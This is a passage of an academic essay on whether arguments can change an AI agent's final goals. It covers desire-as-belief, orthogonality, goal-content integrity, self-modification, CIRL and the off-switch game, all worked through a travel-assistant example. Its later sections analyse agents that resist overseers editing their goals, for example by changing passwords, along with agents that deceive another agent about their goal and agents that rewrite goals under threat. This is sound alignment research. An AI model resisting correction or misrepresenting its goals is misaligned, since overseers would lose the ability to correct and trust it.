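Here V(A) is the value the agent places on A, from 0 to 1, and P is probability. If the equation held for the assistant, convincing it that sleep is good would be enough to make it want the customer to sleep. Lewis proved in 1988 that the equation conflicts with the standard rules for learning. His *Desire as belief II* (1996) gives a simpler proof, which runs as follows.

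Lewis assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a rational agent values A. (This assumption has become known as *invariance*.) The equation is supposed to hold after the agent learns something as well as before. Once it has learned A, the value it places on A must equal the probability that A is good given A. By invariance this is the same as the value it placed on A before, so

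P(A is good given A) = P(A is good)

Whether A is true must be probabilistically independent of whether A is good, and must remain so whatever the agent learns.

Ordinary news can easily break this independence. Let A be "the customer takes the night train". The assistant gives A a probability of 0.5 and "A is good" a probability of 0.4, and treats them as independent. Then a colleague who knows the customer well says, "Either they're taking the night train or it would be good if they did." The news rules out one of the four possibilities, and the assistant scales up the others by dividing each by 0.7:

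| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A is true but not good | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| A is false but would be good | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| A is false and would not be good | 0.30 | 0 |
| **P(A is good)** | **0.40** | **0.57** |
| **P(A is good given A)** | **0.40** | **0.40** |

The equation implies that the assistant should now value the night train at 0.57. But if it then learned that the customer was taking the train, the equation would require it to value the train at only 0.40, which violates invariance. The assistant could keep both the equation and invariance only if it stopped updating its probabilities in the standard way. Lewis preferred to give up the equation.

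Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that loosening the equation doesn't help, because the two probabilities can differ so much that requiring only a rough match or a fixed ratio also fails.

### Replies to the proof

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed a small change: the agent should value A according to the probability that A is good *given A*. In the example, this probability is 0.40 both before and after the news, so no inconsistency arises.

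Lewis answered that this was the wrong kind of anti-Humeanism. As Campbell (2017) reconstructs his answer in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Price's version amounts to measuring everything against a single objective good, so that rational agents with the same evidence and the same starting beliefs must all have the same desires. Lewis tried to refute only a weaker position, which allows rational agents to differ. But the customer needs the stronger position, because if it were true of the assistant, a sound argument that sleep is good would always work.

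Campbell also thinks that Lewis begged the question. He argues that if desire as belief is true, the probability that A is good is the conditional probability that something good happens given A, so it can't vary independently of A in the way the table assumes. He concedes that Lewis could have used his own earlier work on conditionals to argue that no proposition has a probability that behaves like this, though that work is disputed.

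Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's conclusion in another way, by letting the meaning of "A is good" depend on the agent's state of mind. If it means "I approve of A", the proposition it expresses can change whenever the agent's beliefs do. Lewis's proof then no longer applies, because it assumes that the sentence expresses the same proposition before and after the news.

This defense makes it harder to argue the assistant into something. On this reading, two people who disagree about whether sleep is good are each reporting their own attitude, and neither contradicts the other. Hájek and Pettit reply that the two still have something to discuss if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference in attitude then suggests that one of them has made a mistake. The customer can't assume that the assistant's mind works like their own. To convince it that sleep is good, the customer would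 have to convince it that it already approves of sleep.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning fixed and treat each possible world as a pair, with all the ordinary facts in one half and all the facts about what is good in the other. If the probability of a pair is always the product of the probabilities of its halves, the two kinds of fact are independent, and they remain so after an agent learns an ordinary fact. The colleague's message causes a problem only because it mixes the two kinds of fact.

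News about trains or tiredness could change what an agent built this way expects to happen, but could never change its opinion of which fully described outcomes are good. Only an argument about value itself could change that opinion. Bradley and List don't insist that facts and values can always be separated, and they would give up invariance in cases where they can't be.

In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) reject invariance altogether. In the decision theory Lewis used, the desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news that it is true would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news. So coming to believe that something is true changes how desirable it is, and Lewis's proof fails.

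They still think his equation is false, for a simpler reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall off a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation you should want to save her with a strength of nearly 1. Your desire to save both is about twice as strong. But then the probability that it would be good to save both would have to be nearly 2, and no probability can exceed 1. The equation fails because being sure that something is good is different from thinking that it is very good.

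Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already suggested a better version, in which a rational agent wants something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. Expected goodness is an average of how good the thing might be, weighted by the probability of each possibility. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this version is consistent with decision theory as long as the contents of propositions about value aren't fixed.

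Broome thinks that Humeans should accept this too, and they can. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that a rule about what rational agents want doesn't imply that beliefs move anyone by themselves. An agent can believe that sleep is good and irrationally fail to want it. But a Humean who accepts such a rule, and thinks that beliefs about goodness can be about something other than the agent's own desires, has given up the premise that no belief requires an unconnected desire. Lewis's proof does not establish that premise, because it rules out only one equation between believing something good and desiring it, and it needs a doubtful assumption to do so.

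### Reasons and existing motives

Bernard Williams defended something close to that premise without mathematics. In "Internal and External Reasons", reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he argued that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives they already have. A man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink from a glass that contains petrol, even if he thinks it contains gin. Correcting his belief would remove his desire to drink from it.

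Williams's harder case is Owen Wingrave, a character from Henry James. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. On Williams's account, if no sound deliberation would lead Owen from his present motives to wanting to join, his family is wrong to say that he has a reason to, though they may still call him ungrateful.

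Christine Korsgaard replied in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) that whether an argument can produce a new final desire depends entirely on what sound deliberation includes. If some principles of reason lead from beliefs to desires, a rational person can reach new motives by following them. Merely asserting that reasoning has to start from existing motives doesn't rule this out, because that claim is what is in dispute.

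Smith agrees with her about one such principle. Suppose a collector wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy the painting. All his beliefs may be exactly as they should be, and yet something has gone wrong with his reasoning. So reason makes some demands on desires that don't reduce to demands on beliefs. (The principle that people should want the means to their ends needs some qualification. Smith wants money and could get it by killing his wife for the insurance, but he isn't irrational for not wanting to.)

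The Picasso case still starts from a desire. For an argument to make an assistant want to serve a customer's purposes, there would have to be a rational requirement like the one Smith draws from Nagel, that if someone wants something and you can help bring it about, you should want to help. An assistant that accepted this would have to care about the customer's sleep as soon as it learned that the customer wanted to sleep. Smith leaves open whether there is any such requirement. The Humean can't rule it out by appealing to direction of fit, and Korsgaard's point that nobody has ruled it out doesn't show that it exists.

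Sinhababu supports the premise differently, as a claim about human psychology. He argues that reasoning changes people's desires only if a desire is among its premises, because this is the simplest explanation of how people deliberate and feel. He explicitly doesn't claim that this holds for every possible agent. If he is right, his claim is evidence about what the customer could be argued into wanting, but it is almost no evidence about the assistant, whose designer may have given it quite different ways of acquiring desires.

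### Making a vague end specific

People often reason about their ends without reasoning about means to anything. Williams himself gave the example of someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would count as one. If they choose a concert and all goes well, the concert is the entertaining evening, rather than a means to it in the way that a taxi is a means to getting to the concert.

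Most people's final ends are vague, such as having a good career or being a good friend, and much of their practical thinking is working out what those ends involve. Aurel Kolnai, in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), and Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), both emphasized this kind of reasoning. Richardson calls it *specification* and judges a proposed specification by how well it fits with the person's other ends.

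This gives a reason to doubt the premise that an argument gives an agent only beliefs. Suppose the assistant's final aim is for the customer to have a good trip, but nobody has settled what that means. The customer argues that a trip can't be good if it leaves them too tired to give the talk. If the assistant accepts this, it now wants the customer to arrive rested because it considers being rested part of a good trip, not a means to one. The argument has made the assistant's final aim more definite.

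A Humean can accept all of this, since the reasoning began with a desire for a good trip. But the restriction then excludes much less than it seemed to, because an agent whose only final aim is as vague as living well could be persuaded to adopt almost any goal.

Richardson counts a new end as a specification of an old one, rather than a replacement, only if, roughly, whatever satisfies the new end also satisfies the old one. "Arrive in Vienna by train" is a specification of "arrive in Vienna". An assistant that moves from wanting low fares to wanting the customer to arrive rested has replaced its aim, because a €310 flight on which the customer sleeps soundly satisfies the new aim but not the old one.

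An agent that passes the test at every step can't drift outside its original aim, because every instance of each new version is also an instance of the version before it, and so of the original. But this holds only while the original aim has a definite boundary. Specification is supposed to settle questions such as whether an overnight coach counts as a good trip, so the old aim can't always be used to check the new one. Someone could lead the assistant, by steps that each look harmless, from "a good trip" to "a trip with no delays" to "a trip with no changes" to "a trip to somewhere nearer than Vienna". The customer would then be right to say that nobody meant this, even if the assistant couldn't identify the step at which it went wrong.

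Narrowing an aim can also go wrong even when the result stays within that aim. Two assistants could start with the aim of a good trip, which one specifies as a restful trip and the other as an interesting one. Both versions fit the original aim, but the assistants may want incompatible tickets on a given night. The original aim doesn't determine which version is correct, so if either assistant can persuade the other, it must do so by appealing to something else the other wants or believes.

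Most BDI programs do not allow an agent to specify a vague aim in this way. They represent a goal as a formula, such as *in(customer, vienna)*, which is either true or false of a given state. A more specific formula would be a different goal, as in Thangarajah and colleagues' life cycle. An agent can specify an aim only if its designer has left that aim vague, and it needs a way to judge whether a proposed specification is good.

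### A rule for wanting what is good

A designer who wanted the assistant to be open to argument about its ends could give it the rule *if you believe that x is good, desire x*. The rule would go into the option generation function, *options*, which already turns beliefs into desires. In Broome's version, the strength of each desire would equal the expected goodness of its object.

Suppose the assistant has two theories about what makes a trip good. On one of them, only the price matters, and on the other, rest matters too. The numbers say how good each trip would be if the theory were true:

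| | Only price matters | Rest matters too | Expected goodness before the argument | Expected goodness after the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight coach | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Night train | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

At first the assistant is 80 per cent confident that only price matters, so it wants the coach more. The customer then gives an argument that lowers the assistant's confidence to 30 per cent, so it now wants the train more. No fact about coaches or trains has changed, and the assistant hasn't discovered that rest is a means to anything it wanted before.

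A Humean might say that this assistant wanted the good all along, in Lewis's cold way, and has only found out what the good is. That would be accurate if the assistant had a stored desire to bring about whatever is good and wanted the customer rested in order to satisfy it. But the rule could work without such a desire. The assistant could want the customer's rest for its own sake because it believes that rest is good for its own sake. The belief would then be its reason for the desire, not a further goal that the desire serves. Such an assistant would have been argued into a new final desire, and would be one of the non-Humean agents that Sinhababu thinks may be possible.

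The programmer still supplies both the rule and what the assistant treats as evidence that something is good. If the programmer has defined "good" as "cheap", the assistant will follow the rule perfectly, but a customer's arguments about anything other than price won't give it a new final desire. If the programmer has let any incoming message add beliefs about what is good, a stranger could change the assistant's final desires with a single `tell` message. The rule makes the assistant open to argument only if the assistant can distinguish good arguments about value from bad ones, and that ability is much harder to program than the rule.

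The designer also can't assume that an agent will follow the rule just because it is an agent. Much philosophy of action assumes that agents pursue only what they regard as desirable. Velleman calls such an agent "a square" and asks whether a capacity as general as agency could require such a narrow frame of mind. If it doesn't, an agent could believe that something is good and not desire it, without malfunctioning.

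### The tortoise and the regress of rules

Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests that the customer could not argue an assistant that lacks the rule into adopting it. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion, Z, that follows from two premises, A and B. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, "if A and B are true, Z must be true". The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles adds another premise, and so on for ever. The Tortoise lacks the practice of drawing conclusions from premises, and no additional premise can supply that.

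Yudkowsky (2008) applies this to action in *Created Already in Motion*. He invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. The mind won't act on these beliefs unless it also has a process that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the part that controls action. Believing that it would be fuzzle to have such a process doesn't help unless the mind already has a process for rewriting itself to be more fuzzle. The word "good" has no more effect than "fuzzle" on a mind that isn't built to act on it. The customer could convince the assistant that sleep is good, that it ought to want what is good, and that better assistants do, and the assistant could still book the coach.

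Yudkowsky (2008), in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, argues that for any argument, there is a possible mind that it fails to persuade. He asks the reader to imagine a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some argument. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with a little man under the transistor who resets the output to −3 volts. In Yudkowsky's words, compulsion is "a property of minds that process arguments". This applies to beliefs as much as to desires, so it supports the Humeans less than it seems to.

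He also gives a factual example. Two reasoners each draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One concludes that the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red. The other uses the same updating rule but starts from different assumptions, and concludes that the chance is 2/7. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) adds that some possible minds reject *modus ponens*, the rule that "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B".

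If the regress proved that nobody can rationally be argued into a new desire, it would equally prove that nobody can rationally be argued into a new belief, so it can't show that argument is less able to change ends than beliefs about facts. It does show that every reasoner relies on some rules that it didn't acquire through persuasion. In a BDI agent, the rules for revising beliefs are in *brf*, and the agent's designer had to put them there too. The assistant learns from the railway's announcements but not from arguments about sleep because someone wrote code only for the announcements.

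An agent that relies on given rules can still change its opinions. In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a reader objects to building agents that maximise a utility function, because such an agent can never change its mind about ethics. This is true if the function is a list of outcomes and their values, but not in the same way if it gives value to whatever turns out to be good, since the agent can then change its mind about what is good. The same reader hopes that an AI could work out which humans are right about ethics. Yudkowsky asks in reply what code would run while it did so, and where that code came from. The reader answers that other code might have written it in response to data, through too many steps for anyone to trace it back to a programmer. Both can be right, because the judgement has to come from something in the agent, but the designer may not have known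 what that would be.

The two kinds of rule still differ in a way the regress doesn't show. An agent that rejects *modus ponens*, or ignores the railway's announcements, will keep sending the customer to trains that don't run. It will do badly at almost anything it might want, so its designer has a reason to repair it whatever the agent is for. But an assistant without the rule about goodness can go on finding the cheapest coach to Vienna without error. This is the idea behind the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence.

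## Whether an agent would let its final goal be changed

If the orthogonality thesis is true, the travel assistant could understand every good argument for caring about sleep and still book the overnight coach. Even so, it might do nothing to stop the customer from opening its settings and replacing its goal by hand. To resist, it would have to take some action, perhaps changing the password or buying non-refundable coach tickets before the edit took effect.

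An agent can keep its final goal simply because it has no rule for forming desires from beliefs about what is good. To resist a change to that goal, the agent must foresee what would happen if the goal changed and have a reason to prevent the change.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The reasoning behind the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named and defended, has three steps:

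1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use this skill to pursue any final goal.
3. So, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

His examples include an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for some odd exceptions. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were.

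The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones people will build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to mean that nobody can infer a system's final goals from its skill at finding means to ends, so a highly capable system might not care about human welfare. Armstrong points out that a critic would have to claim that there is some goal no efficient real-world agent could have, and that even a highly motivated society with huge resources and a million years would fail to build an agent with that goal.

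*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are not separate in this way, because what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Bostrom could accept this about organisms. He expects that an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring because it evolved, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care about any of them. The objection may bear on which kinds of intelligent system are likely to arise, but it doesn't show that other kinds are impossible.

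Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would support the thesis, since an agent could then learn any number of truths without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. He describes three ways in which the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate:

- The agent may have standing desires that are strong enough to override those beliefs. The customer's exhaustion might move the assistant a little, but never as much as a cheap ticket.
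- High intelligence may not bring the motivating beliefs with it. The assistant could be a superb planner and never come to believe that sleep is good.
- It may be possible to build a highly intelligent system that has nothing like human beliefs and desires. (A BDI agent is not such a system, so this wouldn't help to explain the assistant.)

Bostrom also limits the thesis to intelligence and makes no claim about rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning. The customer could likewise be right that it is irrational to care only about fares, and still fail to persuade the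 assistant to change its goal.

### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the year before, describes an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would go on to work against everything it now wants, so it has a reason to guard its goal in advance. Bostrom calls this reason *goal-content integrity*. The argument runs as follows:

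1. The agent has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It is more likely to work towards that goal in the future if it still has the goal then.
3. It can foresee this, and it chooses its actions by how well they serve its present goal.
4. So it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to that goal.

An agent's reason to protect its goals applies only to its final goals, since it will routinely replace its instrumental goals as it learns more. Other considerations can also outweigh that reason. Omohundro calls tendencies like goal protection "drives", a word Bostrom finds misleading. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise protect its final goal for instrumental reasons, without being attached to it.

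Many BDI agents don't satisfy the third premise. The standard control loop finds plans for current intentions. Unless a programmer gives the agent beliefs about its own code, it never considers what it will want next month, so it has no reason to resist a change to its goals. The first premise can fail too. If the assistant only wants the customer to be in Vienna this Friday, it has no reason to care what it will want on Saturday.

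### Which goal judges the change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into mathematics. In their model of goal change, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each possible history a number from 0 to 1. They define three types of agent:

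- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A *realistic* agent also judges the future by its present utility function, but foresees that a new function would change how it acts.

Suppose the assistant expects to book ten more trips and cares only about price. Under its present goal, a coach is worth 0.9, a night train 0.5 and a flight 0.2. The customer proposes that it care about rest instead, and under that goal a night train would be worth 0.95. The assistant has also discovered a command that would give it a goal that any ticket satisfies perfectly. With that goal, it would book the first ticket on the list, which is always a flight. The table shows what each type of agent expects from the ten trips, without the discount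 that Everitt and colleagues apply to later utility.

| Choice | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal of low fares | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Adopt the goal of rest | 9.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Adopt the goal that any ticket satisfies | 10 | 9 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent chooses the goal that is easiest to satisfy. It prefers the customer's goal to its own only because 9.5 is more than 9, not because of any argument about sleep. It judges each future by a different set of values, which is the same mistake as thinking that the traveller in Paris became better off when his benefit rose from 560 to 1,610. The ignorant agent expects to book coaches whatever it does to its goal, so it is indifferent to changing the goal and might do so by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal.

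Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will modify itself only in ways that keep its actual choices optimal by its original utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges the future by its current utility function.

"Harmless" here means harmless by the standard of the original goal, and they admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". If the original goal was a mistake, the same property becomes a problem. Their theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, but they expect a realistic agent to resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. With the numbers above, the assistant would lose 4 units by its present goal if the customer imposed the goal of rest, so it would be willing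 to give up almost that much to prevent the edit.

### Whether an agent must keep its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because this makes it better at achieving them. Instrumental rationality requires agents to take suitable means to the goals they have. If the assistant abandons the goal of low fares, it will stop looking for cheap coaches, but by then it will no longer have a goal that cheap coaches would serve. An agent that abandons a goal therefore doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has. Choosing goals for good reasons is a different kind of rationality, and the argument for goal preservation doesn't rely on it.

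This is a good objection to the claim that instrumental rationality forbids an agent to give up its goal. It works less well as a prediction about the realistic agent, which chooses at one step the utility function it will have at the next. When it decides, it still has the old goal, and by that goal changing scores 5 and not changing scores 9. An agent built to take the highest-scoring action won't make the change, even if the change would be rational. The objection applies better to an agent that can lose interest in something without deciding to.

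Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports Bostrom on this point with a decision-theoretic analysis. Even if an agent's desires are selected at random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that preserve them.

An agent with several final goals may still do better by giving one up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's final goals without serving the whole set. The same is true of keeping a goal. Suppose the assistant also has the final goal of doing what the customer asks. If resisting the edit would set it back 6 units by that goal, and losing the goal of low fares would set it back only 4, it lets the customer make the change. This matters more for BDI agents, which usually have several desires, than for an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips.

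### Whether an intelligent agent would reconsider

Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that people who worry about superintelligent machines use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that nobody could control would need more of the *general* intelligence that people have. But they think the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine that surpassed people in virtually every domain should be able to do so too.

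They give the example of an adult who, when playing chess with a young child, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win. They also describe a general who loses a battle on purpose to win the war. Neither example has to involve a change of final goal, since the general wanted to win the war all along and the adult presumably wanted the child to be happy.

Müller and Cannon's better argument is that people set an arbitrary limit on how far such reflection can go. They imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear it suppose that it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. But they don't suppose that it could realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

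Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the machine could consider the last of these thoughts. He also thinks it would sometimes reflect on its final goal, though he is unsure how often. But he doubts that reflection would often lead it to change the goal. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. It needs a standard for what counts as better, and it hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Its present goal usually leads to the most. If he is right, the line isn't arbitrary, because the machine can think the thought but judges it by its present goal.

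The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't abandon paperclips for a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The reply also protects the theory from counterexamples, since it implies that anyone who seems to have reasoned their way to a new final goal never had the old one as their final goal.

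People seem to change their final goals. Bostrom suggests that this may often be because they don't know what those goals are, and Häggström attributes the changes to confusion. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that people don't revise their final goals if those goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen. Dung also suggests that people and AI systems may simply differ. These explanations are possible, but none shows that people never reason their way to new final goals. The human case is fairly good evidence that an intelligent mind can revise its final goals, but much weaker evidence that every intelligent mind would.

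*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) defends orthogonality by using "intelligence" for the ability to optimise for a given goal and "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether that goal is worth optimising for. The paper admits that the boundary is not sharp. If the two are separate, the customer can't expect a cleverer assistant to start questioning low fares, and a designer who wants an assistant to question them will have to build in that ability. Müller and Cannon could accept these definitions and still doubt that a machine could surpass people in every domain without being wise.

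### If there are moral truths

Häggström assumes that the machine can compare goals only by the standard of its present goal. A moral realist, who believes that some moral claims are objectively true, can reject this assumption. An intelligent machine would need to discover many truths, including mathematical ones that it can't observe. If it is true that suffering is bad and that paperclips hardly matter, the machine should discover that too, and stop turning people into paperclips.

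Häggström accepts that this would defeat most of his argument, but he thinks it depends on three disputed claims:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but doesn't rule it out. If the last two claims were both true, every sufficiently intelligent agent would have something like the rule a designer could write into the assistant, to desire whatever it believes to be good.

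The idea that moral judgements necessarily motivate is called *moral internalism*. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of metaethicists, philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. (The share who hold both is probably lower than the two figures suggest, since realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.)

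Dung argues that even a strong version of internalism wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. Some people may be able to write excellent ethics papers without feeling any motivation to behave morally. Internalists don't usually deny this, but they say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They could say the same about an assistant that writes "It is wrong to ruin the customer's sleep" and then books the coach. The assistant would book the coach whether or not we called its sentence a moral judgement.

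This deals with internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Dung attributes a different worry to Peter Railton, that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. A system that had learned enough to outwit everyone might then also have become sensitive to moral considerations. Dung replies that ability is different from motivation, and points to programs that learn to play video games by trial and error. Some become very good at collecting points by going in circles, if the reward function favours that. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever its reward function, and this matters more to Railton's suggestion than the video game example.

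### Changing a goal in order to serve it

Sometimes an agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) lists three conditions that cover most such cases: the agent expects the change to serve its old goal better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't apply to these cases, because it assumes that a change inside the agent doesn't affect how its environment responds.

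In one of their examples, Alice is a ticket agent who can find the assistant a fare €100 cheaper than any other, and the assistant promises her a €30 bonus if she does. Once it has the ticket, paying her would only add to the cost of the trip. An assistant whose only goal is to keep costs low won't pay, and Alice can tell this by reading its code.

| What the assistant does | What Alice does | Saving, after any bonus |
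|---|---|---|
| Promises the bonus and keeps its goal as it is | Doesn't look for the fare, because she expects no bonus | €0 |
| Promises the bonus and gives itself the final goal of keeping promises | Finds the fare and receives the bonus | €70 |
| Promises the bonus and fools Alice into thinking that its goal has changed | Finds the fare and receives nothing | €100 |

Judged by its original goal, the assistant does better to really change that goal than to keep it. It would do better still to fool Alice into thinking the goal had changed, so she has a reason to look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many agents to make their goals easier for others to verify.

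If the assistant changes, Alice has persuaded it to adopt a new final goal just by telling it facts, such as that the fare is cheap and that she can read its code. This can happen even if all its reasoning starts from desires it already has. But everything that persuaded it was about money, and she gave it no reason to think that promises are worth keeping for their own sake. If she had offered the same saving on condition that it come to love opera, the same reasoning would have led it to do so.

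Häggström has a more violent example. A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its code and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it to pieces and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. (This works on the two classical theories of rational choice. It seems not to work on *functional decision theory*, a newer and more controversial theory intended partly to let agents make themselves immune to blackmail.)

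The captor is offering the paperclip maximiser a bargain but hasn't proved that wanting paperclips was a mistake. If the maximiser learned that the captor was bluffing before its goal was rewritten, it would have no reason left to change. A proof that ecosystems matter, by contrast, would hold whether or not the captor could carry out its threats. If the maximiser learned of the bluff after the rewrite, it would go on preserving ecosystems because it would then want to.

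An agent can also change its goal to gain an advantage over others. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one of them visibly can't bear to receive less than $80, the other will probably give in, but if both try this, they will get nothing. Miller and colleagues also describe a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies. It makes itself hate green paperclips so that its enemies will make lots of them to hurt it.

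They treat such cases as counterexamples to a *strong* orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases do not refute a *weak* thesis, which says that each combination is possible in some environment. For example, an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not need to bargain, so it could keep its original goal.

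A series of such bargains can leave an agent working against the goal it began with. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to give equal weight to both products. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree because, under their new goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have joined the alliance only after making itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be bad by its original goal. Its ally would also want some protection, because a later change could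 remove the paperclip maximiser's new preference for thumbtacks.

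## Objectives that an agent must learn or reinterpret

The paperclip maximiser and its ally knew what their goals were, and what counted as a paperclip didn't change while they bargained. Some agents lack one of these advantages. A designer may leave an agent to find out what its objective is, or an agent may learn that the world doesn't contain the things its goal was about. In both cases, some of what looked like a desire becomes a matter of belief, and evidence can bear on it.

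### Learning what someone else wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what people want from what they do. A robot that watches someone every morning can learn that they want coffee. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that the robot shouldn't then start wanting coffee for itself. They propose giving it the "fixed objective" of serving the person and letting it learn what that involves.

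Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, CIRL, is a game between a human and a robot, who both score the results by the human's reward function. That function depends on a parameter, θ, which describes what the human values. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. The researchers prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

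The human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the human makes two paperclips, which are worth slightly more than any other pair, the robot infers a clear preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 in the first round and gains 3.2 in the second.

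### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks whether a robot like this would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the travel assistant has found a non-refundable seat on the overnight coach. Booking it is worth +10 to the customer if they care mostly about price and −8 if they care mostly about sleep, and the assistant thinks these equally likely. Its options are worth:

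- **Book immediately:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Ask and wait:** 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

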